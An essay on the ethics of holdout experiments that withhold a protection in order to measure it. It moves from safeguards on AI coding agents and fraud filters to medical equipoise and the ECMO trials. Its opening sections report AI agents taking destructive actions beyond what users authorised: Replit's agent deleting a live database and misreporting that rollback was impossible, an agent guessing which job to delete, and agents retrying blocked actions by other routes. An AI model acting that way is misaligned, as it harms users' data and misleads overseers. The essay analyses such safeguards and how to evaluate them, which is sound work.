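# The ethics of withholding a protection in order to measure whether it works

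## What does it mean to withhold a protection in order to measure it?

A protection is a measure meant to prevent harm, such as a vaccine or a fraud filter. The surest way to learn how much harm it prevents is to withhold it from some cases chosen at random and compare their outcomes with those of the rest. Doctors have run experiments of this kind since the 1940s, and police forces and internet companies adopted the method later. The moral problem is that, if the protection works, some of the people who went without it suffer harm that it would have stopped. Physicians, philosophers and criminologists have argued for decades about when such experiments are acceptable, and the debate now extends to a newer kind of protection, the automatic checks that companies place on AI agents.

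An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to run commands, send messages or change files. Many agents write software, and a mistaken command can delete a company's data. Some operators therefore add a safeguard, a check that can stop an action before the agent carries it out. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that the AI company Anthropic made for its coding agent, Claude Code. A second AI model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed command, then allows or blocks the command. A flagged action is one that the safeguard classifies as harmful and would normally block.

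Suppose that a safeguard of this kind blocked 1,000 actions last month, and that we could see what would have happened if all of them had gone ahead. (The figures are invented.) Of these actions, 900 would have done nothing bad, because the file was a leftover or the command would have failed anyway. Another 60 would have done damage that somebody noticed and undid in an hour or an afternoon. The remaining 40 would have caused a loss that nobody could repair. An operator who reports 1,000 harms prevented has overstated the number of serious ones by a factor of 25.

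### Actions blocked and harm prevented

A case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log shows why the two numbers differ. A user on a shared computing cluster asked the agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the queue, picked the job with the closest matching name, and tried to delete it. Whether the deletion would have hurt anyone depends on facts outside the command. The job might have been the right one, it might have belonged to a colleague who would have noticed it was missing and restarted it, or it might have held a week of unsaved computation. Blocking the deletion is sensible in all of these situations because the agent guessed the target and the user had not clearly authorised deleting it, regardless of how much damage would have followed.

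Damage that looks final sometimes turns out to be repairable. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin, and its messages indicated that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin then recovered the data by hand (Fortune, 2025). Anyone who classified the deletion that day from the agent's account would have wrongly put it among the 40 final cases instead of the 60 repairable ones.

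Blocks are easy to count, and operators publish the counts. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports that the safeguard in the coding tool Cursor blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption of the user. Both figures measure friction for users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also presents some blocks as harm prevented. Its most persuasive example is an attempt to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (a pod is a small group of programs on a cluster), with deletions queued that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of chips. In that case, the loss would have followed almost directly from the command. The announcement also offers as "evidence it's doing real work" that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, contained a block. This is much weaker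 evidence, because a safeguard can block an action that would have caused no loss.

Blocking an action also does not guarantee that the harm is prevented. After a block, Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer path, and it asks the user what to do only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic says the agent usually finds a safer path, but it could also find another way to do the same damage. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, measured the effect of such retries in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and counted any executed action that broke a written policy as harm. If they had assumed that every refusal ended the episode, they would have predicted harm in 24.5% of episodes under one version of a safeguard and 10.0% under another. When they ran both versions live and let the agent try again, harm occurred in 28.8% and 16.5% of episodes.

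The operator therefore wants to know how much more harm occurs when flagged actions go ahead than when the safeguard is on. In the invented example, if the agent would have caused the same loss another way in 10 of the 40 cases, the safeguard prevented 30 serious losses.

### Why the 40 stay hidden, and what a holdout reveals

While the operator blocks every flagged action, nobody can observe the 40, because a deletion that never ran has no outcome. The log records only the command and the refusal, so the 900, the 60 and the 40 may look alike in it. Another year of blocking would add more refusals to the log, but no outcomes. Reviewers could estimate the outcomes by reading the commands, which works tolerably for the two thousand pods but badly for the job with the similar name.

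Payment companies met the problem earlier. Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses, warns merchants in its documentation that they cannot know which blocked charges would have been fraudulent. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk he gave while a manager at Stripe, Manapat proposed letting through a random 5% of the payments that would otherwise be blocked. Stripe's model gives each payment a fraud score, and in his example the company blocks everything above 50. In his invented figures, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50. The company lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 prove to be fraud. Each payment let through represents 20 high scorers, so the company can infer about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through anyway, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. By the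 same arithmetic, a full block would have refused about 20,000 honest payments, which the company could not otherwise have counted.

Manapat gave a second reason for withholding the protection. In his account, the company retrained its model a year later, and the new model did much worse. He attributed this to the old model's blocking, which had removed most of the fraud from the new model's training data.

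A holdout is a randomly chosen share of cases in which the operator switches off or overrides the protection to compare outcomes with and without it. For the coding agent, a 5% holdout would let 50 of the 1,000 flagged actions run. On average, 45 would do nothing, 3 would cause damage that somebody undoes, and 2 would cause lasting loss. Multiplying by 20 recovers the totals of 60 and 40 for all 1,000 actions. But there is about a one in eight chance that none of the 50 causes a lasting loss, and the operator would then wrongly infer that the safeguard had prevented nothing serious. A holdout of 200 actions nearly eliminates that risk, but it raises the expected number of lasting losses from two to eight.

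The cases must be chosen at random. If an engineer picked 50 flagged actions that looked safe, the result would apply only to actions that look safe. Under random assignment, chance decides which cases get the protection, so on average the two groups differ in nothing else. Comparisons without it are hard to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Among sessions in which users approved commands by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% among those with the automatic check. The gap may well be real, but at the time users or their employers chose which mode to use, and those who chose the automatic check may have had different work or habits.

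The control arm is the group in an experiment that does not get the measure being tested, which here means the flagged actions that the operator allows to run. What the control arm goes without is usually judged against the baseline, which is what people would have received without the experiment. In many company experiments the control arm stays at the baseline. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) describes the common practice of keeping a long-running holdout group of users who never receive new features. LinkedIn, according to *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022), kept 2% of its members out of more than 100 experiments to measure their joint effect, and those members kept the product they already had. But if an operator already blocks every flagged action, a holdout takes the user below the baseline by letting some of those actions run.

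Finding the baseline takes care because people without the protection being tested may still have others. In Meta's 2020 experiment on untrustworthy content, the control group was already receiving 63 emergency election measures that the company had applied to all users. A re-analysis of a companion study, cited in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), estimates that these measures had cut the share of such content in ordinary feeds by around 24%. The experiment could therefore measure only the effect of reducing it further. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about American courts, where a judge without a risk score still decides using discretion. For a coding agent, the alternative to the automatic check may be a user who reads and approves each command,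 or no check at all, and the harm the check prevents depends on which it is.

### The moral difficulty

In the 50-action holdout, the operator should expect about two lasting losses that the safeguard would probably have stopped, though nobody can say beforehand which users will suffer them. If the safeguard is useless, the holdout does no harm and spares some users a pointless refusal. The more harm the safeguard prevents, the more the experiment lets through. The more reason the operator had to expect that harm, the harder it is to explain to someone whose data is gone.

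Refusing to measure also has drawbacks. Blocking the 900 harmless actions interrupts somebody's work 900 times, and people may entrust valuable systems to a safeguard that does little. For payments, Manapat suggested that a risk team set a budget, perhaps $10,000 a month, for fraud it lets through on purpose. He would let payments through fairly often when they score just above 50 and almost never when they score near 100, where the model rates fraud as nearly certain, and then weight each payment let through by one over its chance of passing. That yields the same kind of estimate with fewer obvious frauds. This approach works best where the harm is money that someone can refund.

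### Five features on which the cases differ

Much depends on whether experts doubt the protection or are confident in it before the experiment starts. In medical ethics, uncertainty about which of two options is better is called equipoise. Confidence can also vary within one experiment. An engineer may be sure that killing two thousand pods would be a disaster but have no idea whether killing a similarly named job would be.

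It also matters who bears the harm, which may not fall on the operator who gains the knowledge. In Manapat's description of card fraud, the business that sold the goods pays when the cardholder disputes the charge, so letting a payment through for measurement can cost a merchant money. In the cluster example, the person harmed might be a colleague who never used the agent. Such a person is a bystander, someone who is not a participant in an experiment but can be harmed by it.

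Whether the people who bear a risk agreed to it is a separate question, because some may never have been told about it. An operator can ask its users to join a holdout, but it can hardly ask the other people whose jobs the agent might mistake for a user's, because it doesn't know in advance who they will be.

The harm may be slight or grave, reversible or irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions appeared to be irreversible, based on a sample of nearly a million actions rated by the company's own model. That is reassuring about agents in general, but a holdout draws only on flagged actions. Anthropic's safeguard specifically targets irreversible and destructive actions, so they presumably make up a much larger share of the actions it flags.

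The last feature is whether the same thing could be learned another way. Zhao and colleagues saved the state of their sandbox just before risky steps and later reran only the episodes that a new safeguard would have interrupted. Their predictions came within one percentage point of the live results, used half as many agent calls as a live test, and exposed no users. But a sandbox contains no colleagues or customers. *AgentGuard* (2026) compares 300 guarded runs of coding tasks with what the same agent did unguarded. Reviewers found that the guard prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs and had an adverse effect in 32, including seven in which it introduced abnormal behaviour. An abnormal action is still not a loss, so the gap between the 1,000 and the 40 remains. Tocker's *Virtual Control Group* (2022), written at Meta, avoids experiments altogether and estimates fraud among blocked payments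 from similar payments that were allowed. He wanted an alternative to control groups because they let bad activity into the system, and because regulation or the product often rules them out. When the simulated data did not follow the form his model assumed, the better methods' 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about three-quarters of the time.

Three experiments that people still argue over differ on nearly all of these features. In the 1990s, researchers in several African and Asian countries gave a placebo to some pregnant women with HIV, after a trial in the United States and France had shown that the drug zidovudine sharply reduced transmission from mother to baby. In Minneapolis in 1981 and 1982, police officers who answered calls about minor domestic assaults followed a random assignment to arrest the suspect, send him away for some hours or only give advice. For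 one week in January 2012, Facebook showed nearly 700,000 users fewer emotional posts, without asking them, to see whether the mood of their own posts would change.

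## When may a doctor leave a patient's treatment to chance?

Patients expect their doctor to give them the treatment the doctor thinks best. In a randomised trial, the doctor instead gives whichever treatment a sealed envelope or a computer picks at random. A doctor who believes one of the two treatments is better is then knowingly giving some patients the one they think is worse, and the people who benefit are mostly future patients.

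Charles Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, described this conflict in *Medical Experimentation* (1974), which brought the word "equipoise" into research ethics. He took the doctor's duty to be "unqualified fidelity" to the patient's health, so a doctor may enrol a patient in a trial only while uncertain which treatment is better for that patient. As the philosopher Alex John London explains in *Equipoise* (2020), Fried's doctor adds up the benefits and harms of each treatment, weighted by their probabilities. If two drugs each have a 75% chance of helping and one of them would help more, the doctor must prescribe that one. Uncertainty about some of the details is not enough, because the totals must be equal.

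### A tie that one patient can break

In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the McGill University bioethicist Benjamin Freedman used the term theoretical equipoise for the state in which an individual investigator finds the evidence for two treatments exactly balanced. He thought that hardly any trial could start or finish if investigators had to be in this state. Researchers don't usually test a new treatment unless they have some reason to think it will work, and they collect those reasons while planning the trial, so the treatment already looks promising to them when the first patient arrives.

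Even if a doctor has no reason to prefer either treatment when a trial begins, the first results soon give one. Suppose the doctor knows nothing about treatments A and B and considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for each (a uniform prior). The probability that B is better is then 1/2. The first patient gets B and recovers, and the second gets A and dies. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, the doctor should now treat B's success rate as the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1, and A's as the smaller of two others. B is worse only if both of its numbers are below both of A's. This happens in one of the six equally likely ways to split four numbers into two pairs, so after two patients the probability that B is better is 5/6.

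Under Fried's requirement, the doctor would have to stop after the first pair and give everybody B. But two patients are very weak evidence. If A and B each cured exactly half of all patients, the first pair would still have different outcomes half the time, and the doctor would then be five-sixths sure of a difference that doesn't exist.

Freedman argued that the last pair of patients in a trial adds no more to the statistical result than the first pair, so a doctor who feels uneasy about enrolling patients when the result is just short of significance should have felt uneasy after the first pair. He thought such unease was already harming research. Taylor and colleagues had reported in 1984 that a breast cancer trial failed to recruit enough patients, largely because the surgeons were not in equipoise about the treatments.

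He also objected that theoretical equipoise is easily upset, whether by a hunch or by a graph whose scale makes a small difference look large, and that it suits only simple questions, such as which drug lowers a fever more. Most choices of treatment trade effectiveness against several side effects, and nobody can say when such a mixture is exactly balanced. London adds that Fried's requirement allows research most readily where it is least useful. If doctors have good evidence that two treatments are equally good, they may run a trial to its end, and the trial will probably confirm what they already knew.

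### Altruism and conscription

Other writers had proposed solving the problem by weakening the duty to give the best treatment. The statistician Paul Meier suggested that most of us would give up a modest expected gain to help others learn something valuable, just as we accept small risks for convenience. Freedman replied that many people are not that altruistic, and that very ill patients, whom many of the most important trials need, may be the least altruistic. He added that doctors might refuse even if their patients agreed. He offered no figures for these guesses about how people behave. He rejected the proposal mainly because he thought medicine could keep its duty to patients and still run trials.

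The philosopher Don Marquis wrote that perhaps only an ethics that justified conscripting people into research could justify what doctors were already doing. Freedman answered that conscription might allow trials to continue but would hardly justify them, and that somebody would have to conscript the doctors too. The philosopher Arthur Schafer argued that the balance depends on the patient's values. A doctor may prefer treatment B, but a patient who minds its side effects may consider the two treatments equally good. Freedman thought this might help with treatments whose side effects are known and differ, but not when the question is whether a treatment works at all. He also held that a competent doctor doesn't offer a treatment they believe is inferior, even to a patient who would accept it.

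### Disagreement among experts

Freedman's solution requires uncertainty in the profession rather than in the individual doctor. Clinical equipoise exists when competent experts honestly disagree about which treatment is better, whatever the individual investigator thinks. Each expert may be quite sure, as long as each recognises that responsible colleagues hold the opposite view and have some evidence for it. Freedman set two conditions for an ethical trial. The experts must disagree in this way when the trial starts, and its design must make it reasonable to expect that the results, if it is completed successfully, will settle the dispute.

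Freedman thought a trial comparing A with B should not end just because the investigators would want B for their own families. Many people thought that it should, but he argued that medical knowledge belongs to the profession. Doctors get their licences by showing that they have learned what the profession accepts, and courts judge malpractice by what other doctors do. A preference that wouldn't persuade colleagues therefore has no special authority over a patient's treatment, however strongly the doctor feels it. Whether a patient sees a doctor who favours B or an equally good one who favours A is also partly luck. London points out that if the trial were banned, some patients would still get A and others B, and nobody would find out which group was worse off.

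I find this persuasive about patients in general, but less so about a patient who chose a particular doctor because she trusts his judgment. He would give her B outside the trial but may give her A inside it. Freedman answers that the doctor can tell her about his preference, and may be obliged to if it is strong, and that she can decline to take part. So his theory relies heavily on consent, although the definition of clinical equipoise doesn't mention it.

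Paul Miller and Charles Weijer tried to keep both requirements in *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003). The profession has to be in equipoise before an ethics committee approves the trial, and the individual doctor has to be uncertain before enrolling a patient. Schwab (2004), in *Determining Research through Underdetermined Treatment*, objected that this brings back the fragile judgment Freedman wanted to remove. In later work, Miller and Weijer let a doctor enrol a patient unless the doctor thinks doing so would be medically irresponsible and has evidence that ought to convince colleagues. London replies that if this duty is weaker than the one Fried described, it doesn't meet Miller and Weijer's own standard, and if it is the same duty, it has the same problems.

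The two formal conditions also exclude some trials. Freedman thought it unethical to test Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy, because no experts supported it, so there was no disagreement to resolve. A trial must also be able to settle the dispute, which excludes one so narrow that practising doctors couldn't use its results. Clinical equipoise rules out a placebo where doctors already have a proven treatment, and this became central to the argument over the HIV trials in Africa and Asia. Because Freedman, like Fried, started from the doctor's duty to a patient, London and others have asked what his rule means for researchers who are not doctors.

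### Who may see the results early?

Researchers can stay uncertain during a trial by not seeing its interim results. An independent data monitoring committee reviews the results and can stop the trial, while the doctors who enrol patients do not see them. The committee usually follows a stopping rule, set in advance, for how strong the evidence of a difference must be to end the trial. The rule has to be strict because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If two treatments are equally good and a committee tests for a difference at the usual 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions, it will wrongly find one in about 14% of trials.

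Freedman denied that a committee solves the doctor's ethical problem. Doctors have to act on what they know about a patient's treatment and also find out whatever bears on it. He argued that agreeing not to learn the interim results is like failing to call the laboratory for a patient's test results. A committee also does nothing about preferences the doctor had before the trial began.

The laboratory comparison is a good argument against Fried's view, on which even a slight lead for B should change the patient's treatment. It is much weaker if we accept clinical equipoise, because a lead that would not persuade other experts then gives the doctor no reason to switch. The patient therefore loses nothing if the doctor hasn't seen it. The committee's job is to catch a lead that would persuade those experts. Freedman wrote that only people who know the interim results, whether a committee or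 the investigators, can judge whether clinical equipoise persists. In his view, it ends when they believe that no open-minded clinician who knew the results would still favour A, and this can happen well before the trial's planned end.

### An artificial lung for newborns

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) is a hard test for Freedman's rule, because the doctors who ran the first trial in newborns were convinced it worked. Tubes carry a baby's blood to a machine that adds oxygen, warms the blood and returns it, so the baby's lungs can rest. From the late 1970s, doctors used ECMO on newborns whose lungs were failing, many of them full-term and otherwise healthy.

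Robert Bartlett, a surgeon at the University of Michigan, was one of the pioneers of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO). In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) reported that 28 of 40 dying babies over 2 kg had survived in their earlier work with ECMO. They put the chance of survival without it at about 10%. Other specialists had reasons for doubt. A 1970s trial in adults had found survival of around 10% with or without ECMO, according to the review in *CESAR*, a later adult trial. Another hospital reported in 1985 that all 15 of its newborns with the same lung condition had survived on a modified form of ordinary ventilation. So experts honestly disagreed, even though the Michigan team was not in equipoise.

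**Michigan.** Bartlett and colleagues felt compelled to run a randomised trial but were reluctant to withhold ECMO from half the babies. They chose randomised play-the-winner, a form of adaptive allocation, in which the odds of getting each treatment change as results come in. The method works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. A ball drawn at random decides each baby's treatment and is then put back. If the baby survives on ECMO or dies on conventional treatment, an ECMO ball is added. Otherwise, a conventional ball is added. The random draws end when ten balls of one kind have been added.

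The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional treatment and died. This is exactly the pair of results in the worked example, and it moved the odds for the third baby to 3 to 1 in favour of ECMO. The next eight draws all came up ECMO, and all eight babies survived. The team then gave ECMO to two more babies, who also survived. The final count was no deaths among 11 babies on ECMO and one death in a control arm of one. (Three of the 11 died after they had left hospital.)

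The lack of controls was foreseeable from the rule. If every baby on ECMO lived and every baby on conventional treatment died, the urn would gain an ECMO ball after each baby, and the chance of having at most one control among the first ten babies would be about 36%. Bartlett and colleagues later wrote that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. The single control was also the sickest baby in the trial.

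With the same uniform priors as before, the probability that ECMO is better is 90/91, or about 99%. But the trial provides almost no information about how many babies would have survived without ECMO, since the 95% range for that survival rate runs from about 1% to 84%. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that their study "proves" that ECMO improves survival, but that conclusion depends on their estimate that about 90% of such babies would otherwise have died. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) reanalyses the trial and concludes that stopping it was sensible only for someone who already thought ECMO probably had some effect.

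*Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes a trial that James Ware and colleagues began in February 1986 at two Harvard hospitals in Boston because they found the Michigan evidence insufficient. According to lecture slides by Robert Truog, a physician and ethicist, the two sides of the dispute worked in the same building. Newborns received conventional treatment on the seventh floor, where the neonatologists opposed ECMO and had never offered it, and ECMO on the fifth floor, where the anaesthesiologists and surgeons favoured it and had already used it on other newborns.

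Ware's team expected ECMO to make a huge difference. Of 13 babies with severe disease whom the hospitals had treated conventionally in 1982 and 1983, 11 had died. An ordinary trial with ten babies in each group would have been big enough to detect a difference of that size, but the team feared that eight or more of the ten controls would die. A standard sequential stopping rule would have been little better. One such rule compares babies in pairs and counts only the pairs in which exactly one baby survives. It would have stopped the trial early only if the survivor had been the baby given ECMO in all of the first five such pairs, or in eight of the first nine.

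The team therefore limited the number of deaths. In each block of four babies, they randomly assigned two to ECMO and two to conventional treatment. Once four babies had died in either group, random assignment would end and every later baby would get the other treatment. This second phase would last until four babies had died on that treatment too, or until enough had survived to establish that it was better. After 19 babies had entered the trial, four of the ten on conventional treatment had died and none of the nine on ECMO. The next 20 babies therefore all got ECMO, and one of them died.

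The evidence from the first 19 babies fell just short of the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Starting from a one-third probability each that ECMO was better, worse or no different, Ware calculated an 89% probability that it was better and a 1% probability that it was worse. He thought further random assignment would have been difficult to defend. Some of his colleagues thought it should have continued, because the last 20 babies had no controls treated at the same time.

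Donald Berry, a statistician, replied in the same journal that the trial should never have assigned babies to conventional treatment, because earlier records already showed that ECMO worked. He was right about ECMO and right that the records were extensive, but Ware's own figures show how badly such records can mislead. They had suggested that around 85% of the controls would die, and only 40% did. The researchers had based that estimate on 13 babies they found by searching old charts for a group with high mortality, which tends to exaggerate the danger. Berry's partial answer was that the Michigan babies had been sicker than the Boston ones.

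Both American teams used a procedure that is hard to reconcile with Freedman's emphasis on informing patients. They assigned each baby to a treatment first, then sought consent only from the parents of babies who were to get ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues argued that asking earlier would confuse distraught families, who might later blame themselves for choosing the "wrong" treatment. Ware believed the procedure was justified but admitted that withholding information from the parents of the control babies raised difficult questions. The Michigan doctors had the kind of strong preference that Freedman said doctors might be obliged to disclose, but they did not ask the parents of the one baby who went without ECMO for consent.

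**United Kingdom.** In the early 1990s, British doctors were still reluctant to refer babies for ECMO, partly because they worried that it would save babies who would then be severely disabled. Between 1993 and 1995, a trial enrolled 185 newborns from 55 hospitals. Each baby had an equal chance of being referred to an ECMO centre or staying on conventional treatment, and the odds stayed the same throughout. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) reports that 30 of the 93 babies referred for ECMO died, compared with 54 of the 92 who stayed on conventional treatment. An independent data monitoring committee saw the gap and advised stopping, and recruitment ended in November 1995, about two months early.

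### What the adaptive designs spared, and what they left open

If the Michigan team had divided its 12 babies equally, five more would have gone without ECMO. By the team's own expectations, about four of those five would have died unnecessarily, or about two at the death rate among the Boston controls. In Boston, continuing to divide the babies equally would have put about ten of the last 20 on conventional treatment, leading to three or four more deaths if the death rates had held. Avoiding that many deaths is a large benefit in such small trials.

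But the Michigan trial failed Freedman's condition that a trial should be likely to settle the dispute. Its design reduced the doctors' discomfort by reducing the number of controls, and having so few was the main reason sceptics didn't accept the result. The four deaths among the Boston controls were partly a result of this. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) attributes the rarity of designs like Michigan's over the following 20 years largely to the controversy over the ECMO trials.

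London defends adaptive allocation in principle. He compares assigning a patient in the trial to sending them to an expert picked at random, with the odds matching the shares of experts who currently favour each treatment. As evidence comes in, some experts change their minds and the odds move. Every patient still gets a treatment that a reasonable minority of experts would recommend for that patient, so nobody gets one that the profession regards as inferior. This seems right to me if the odds follow expert opinion, but the Michigan odds did not. They reached 3 to 1 after two babies and 11 to 1 after ten, while many specialists elsewhere remained unpersuaded even by the full trial.

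Ware also worried that a trial whose odds shift gradually can spend a long time giving an occasional patient a treatment that looks inferior. Doctors would find it hard to explain to that patient's family why the evidence was strong enough to protect nine babies in ten but not theirs. The Boston design avoided this by switching in one step from equal odds to giving every baby the treatment that looked better.

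Neither American design could have answered the British doctors' question about disability, which needed many survivors and years of follow-up. Elbourne, Field and Mugford (2002), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, reviewed all four trials in newborns, including a small one in Syracuse, New York, and found that the estimate of how many lives ECMO saves came overwhelmingly from the UK trial. Only the UK trial could show whether the survivors were worse off. At the age of four, 30 of the 60 children assessed from the ECMO group had some disability, compared with 22 of the 35 from the conventional group, so the fear that ECMO merely replaced deaths with disabilities was mistaken. Even with 185 babies in the trial, the long-term benefit remained unclear for babies with a hole in the diaphragm, because only three of the 35 with this condition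 lived to the age of four.

Twenty-four more babies died in the conventional group than in the ECMO group. Most of the babies in the conventional group would probably not have had ECMO without the trial, since British doctors were referring so few babies for it. On that view, the trial gave the treatment to 93 babies and left the other 92 no worse off than they would have been. But the five British centres that offered ECMO had agreed to give it to newborns only within the trial. A doctor who was already convinced that ECMO worked could therefore seek it for a baby in Britain only by entering the baby in the trial, with an even chance of being assigned to it.

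## Does the rule bind people who are not treating anyone?

Fried and Freedman derived equipoise from what a doctor owes a patient. Police chiefs, housing departments and software companies owe nobody medical care, but they also run experiments in which some people go without a protection. If the rule rests only on the doctor's duty, it does not bind them. London takes this as a sign that the foundation is wrong, because if two teams ran the same experiment with the same risks, only the one led by a doctor would have to follow the rule. Some bioethicists have concluded that doctors should give up the rule too. Others have tried to base it on a duty that people outside medicine share.

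### Research is not therapy

The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody want doctors to give up the rule of clinical equipoise. They first challenged it over trials in which some patients get a placebo although a proven treatment exists. Critics had used the rule to condemn all such trials, and in 2002 Miller and Brody rejected those arguments in *What makes placebo-controlled trials unethical?* The following year, in *A critique of clinical equipoise*, they made the broader claim that research and therapy have fundamentally different ethics.

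*Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007) argues that clinical equipoise combines two principles that people mistake for one. The first is that a trial needs an open question, which the paper calls an honest null hypothesis. The second is that nobody in a trial may get a treatment that doctors know to be inferior. For example, a new depression drug may look promising in an early trial in which everybody knows they are taking it. Nobody knows yet whether it works better than a placebo, so the question is open. But established antidepressants have beaten placebos, so patients given a placebo in the next trial would get something that doctors know to be inferior.

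Freedman and his colleagues recommended comparing a new antidepressant with an established one instead of a placebo. Miller and Brody reply that depression comes and goes and that many patients improve on a placebo. If half the patients improve on each drug, both drugs may work, or as many patients may have improved without either. A placebo group can show which is true.

Miller and Brody also deny that a doctor running a trial could fulfil a doctor's ordinary duty. Doctors owe patients an individual judgment, so a doctor who picked a patient's drug by tossing a coin, and arranged not to know which drug it was, would fail the patient even if the two drugs were equally good. Miller and Brody write that describing the trial as ordinary care turns the doctor into a "medication-dispensing machine". On their view, either blind randomised trials are always wrong or a researcher's obligations differ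 from a treating doctor's, and they accept the second conclusion.

Critics who reject equipoise replace it with a ban on exploitation. In their view, research aims to help future patients, but there are limits researchers may not cross for anyone's benefit. The study must ask a valuable question and have a sound design, and researchers must choose participants fairly, avoid excessive risks, and obtain informed consent. Even a minor risk is unjustified if the study is worthless, and a study's great value does not excuse a risk that would otherwise be unacceptable.

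Miller and Brody's view applies to a police chief as easily as to a doctor, since it does not depend on medicine. Its weakness is that they give no measure of when a risk becomes excessive. They conceded that their account of exploitation was thin, and that a doctor who runs a trial may also owe participants whatever medical benefit the trial's design allows.

### The defence of the doctor's duty, and a problem with timing

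Paul Miller and Charles Weijer defend the doctor's duty by dividing a trial into components. Treatments must meet clinical equipoise. Procedures that serve only the research, such as an extra blood test, must carry as little risk as possible, and the knowledge must be worth that risk. Franklin Miller and Brody think this gives arbitrary results. Suppose researchers leave people with major depression untreated for six weeks to scan their brains, while a drug trial gives its control group a placebo for the same period. Both groups run the same risk of getting worse, but the two-part test can allow the brain study and forbid the drug trial, even though a placebo might do some good.

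London reports that Paul Miller and Weijer answer that doctors owe a duty of care to people who are sick. He sympathises, but points out that a patient who gives blood for research is just as sick as one who gets the placebo. A duty that forbade any harm to a patient would also stop a doctor from removing a healthy kidney for donation. If the duty is loose enough to allow the donation, it no longer sets a clear limit on the risks of research. Paul Miller and Weijer have also argued that clinical equipoise can rest on the trust between a state and its citizens, which would extend it beyond medicine. But they keep a separate condition on the individual doctor's judgment, so only half of their rule applies to a researcher who is not a doctor.

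The philosopher Fred Gifford has argued since 1995 that clinical equipoise fails because it ends too early. A doctor who must treat one patient today should choose B as soon as the evidence leans towards B. A regulator deciding whether to approve B for everybody needs much stronger evidence, since a mistake would do far more harm. Clinical equipoise ends when the last expert gives up A, but Gifford points out that this expert may only just have been persuaded, and that most of the experts may still want more data before changing general practice.

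The gap is widest when the experts start from the same opinions. If they had all begun with the uniform priors of the two-patient example, the first pair of results would have moved each of them to a five-sixths probability that B is better. Nobody would then favour A, and the trial would have to stop after two patients. A profession that shares a bias towards B would stop a trial too soon in much the same way. Gifford thinks that if researchers carry on to the usual threshold, they are saying something false when they tell later participants that the profession is undecided.

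London's version of the rule softens this objection. He also recognises uncertainty when experts agree that nobody has yet established which treatment is better, and two patients establish very little. But someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough. The longer the experts wait, the more they trade the interests of present patients for those of future ones, a trade Freedman had hoped to avoid. The same gap exists outside medicine. For example, a police force needs less evidence to decide how to handle tonight's call than to rewrite its standing orders.

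Gifford has some sympathy for the ban on exploitation but finds it too vague to judge. He expects the question of expert opinion to come up again whenever someone has to decide whether a risk is small enough.

### Equal concern

London replaces the doctor's duty with an obligation that everyone has. Under this obligation, which he calls the principle of equal concern, research must not undermine any participant's standing as the moral and political equal of the other participants and of the community that the research serves. Following the philosopher John Rawls, London argues that everyone, whatever they want from life, needs certain physical and mental abilities and social freedoms in order to form, pursue and change a plan for their life. He calls this shared need a basic interest. Personal interests, such as an interest in having a full head of hair, depend on a particular plan.

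London derives three requirements from the principle. Researchers must remove any risk that isn't needed to learn how to better protect people's basic interests. If illness or some other danger already threatens a participant's basic interests, the participant must get protection that at least a reasonable minority of the relevant experts would consider the best available. This is the part of clinical equipoise that London keeps, but the experts need not be doctors, and for a public health hazard they would be public health specialists. Participants may also accept some further risk to their basic interests purely to help others, up to the level that society accepts in similar public service, such as paramedics, lifeguards and volunteer firefighters provide.

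The distinction between interests explains some judgments that the doctor's duty does not. Most people think that researchers may test a new baldness cure or a remedy for mild hay fever against a placebo, although effective treatments exist for both. Paul Miller and Weijer allow such trials because they think a competent doctor may leave these conditions untreated. London replies that doctors do recommend the treatments, just as they do for serious illness, and that patients can refuse either kind. Hay fever differs from serious illness in what is at stake, because people with hay fever can usually carry on with their lives despite the discomfort.

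London and the defenders of the exploitation view disagree about the six-week placebo trial in depression. Suppose depression has left a woman unable to work, and established drugs help many people like her. She understands this and still agrees to enter a trial in which she may get a placebo. Doctors will see her every week and treat her if she gets worse. Miller and Brody could approve the trial if the placebo made the result much more reliable, the monitoring kept the risk low, and her consent was sound.

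These grounds would not satisfy London. Depression this severe threatens her basic interests, and no reasonable minority of experts would prescribe six weeks of placebo for it. He would make an exception only if no other feasible design could answer the question and the risk stayed within what society accepts for volunteer firefighters. So London would require a larger trial against an established drug if it would also tell doctors what they need to know. Miller and Brody could still prefer the placebo trial, because it gives a clearer answer and exposes fewer people to an unproven drug.

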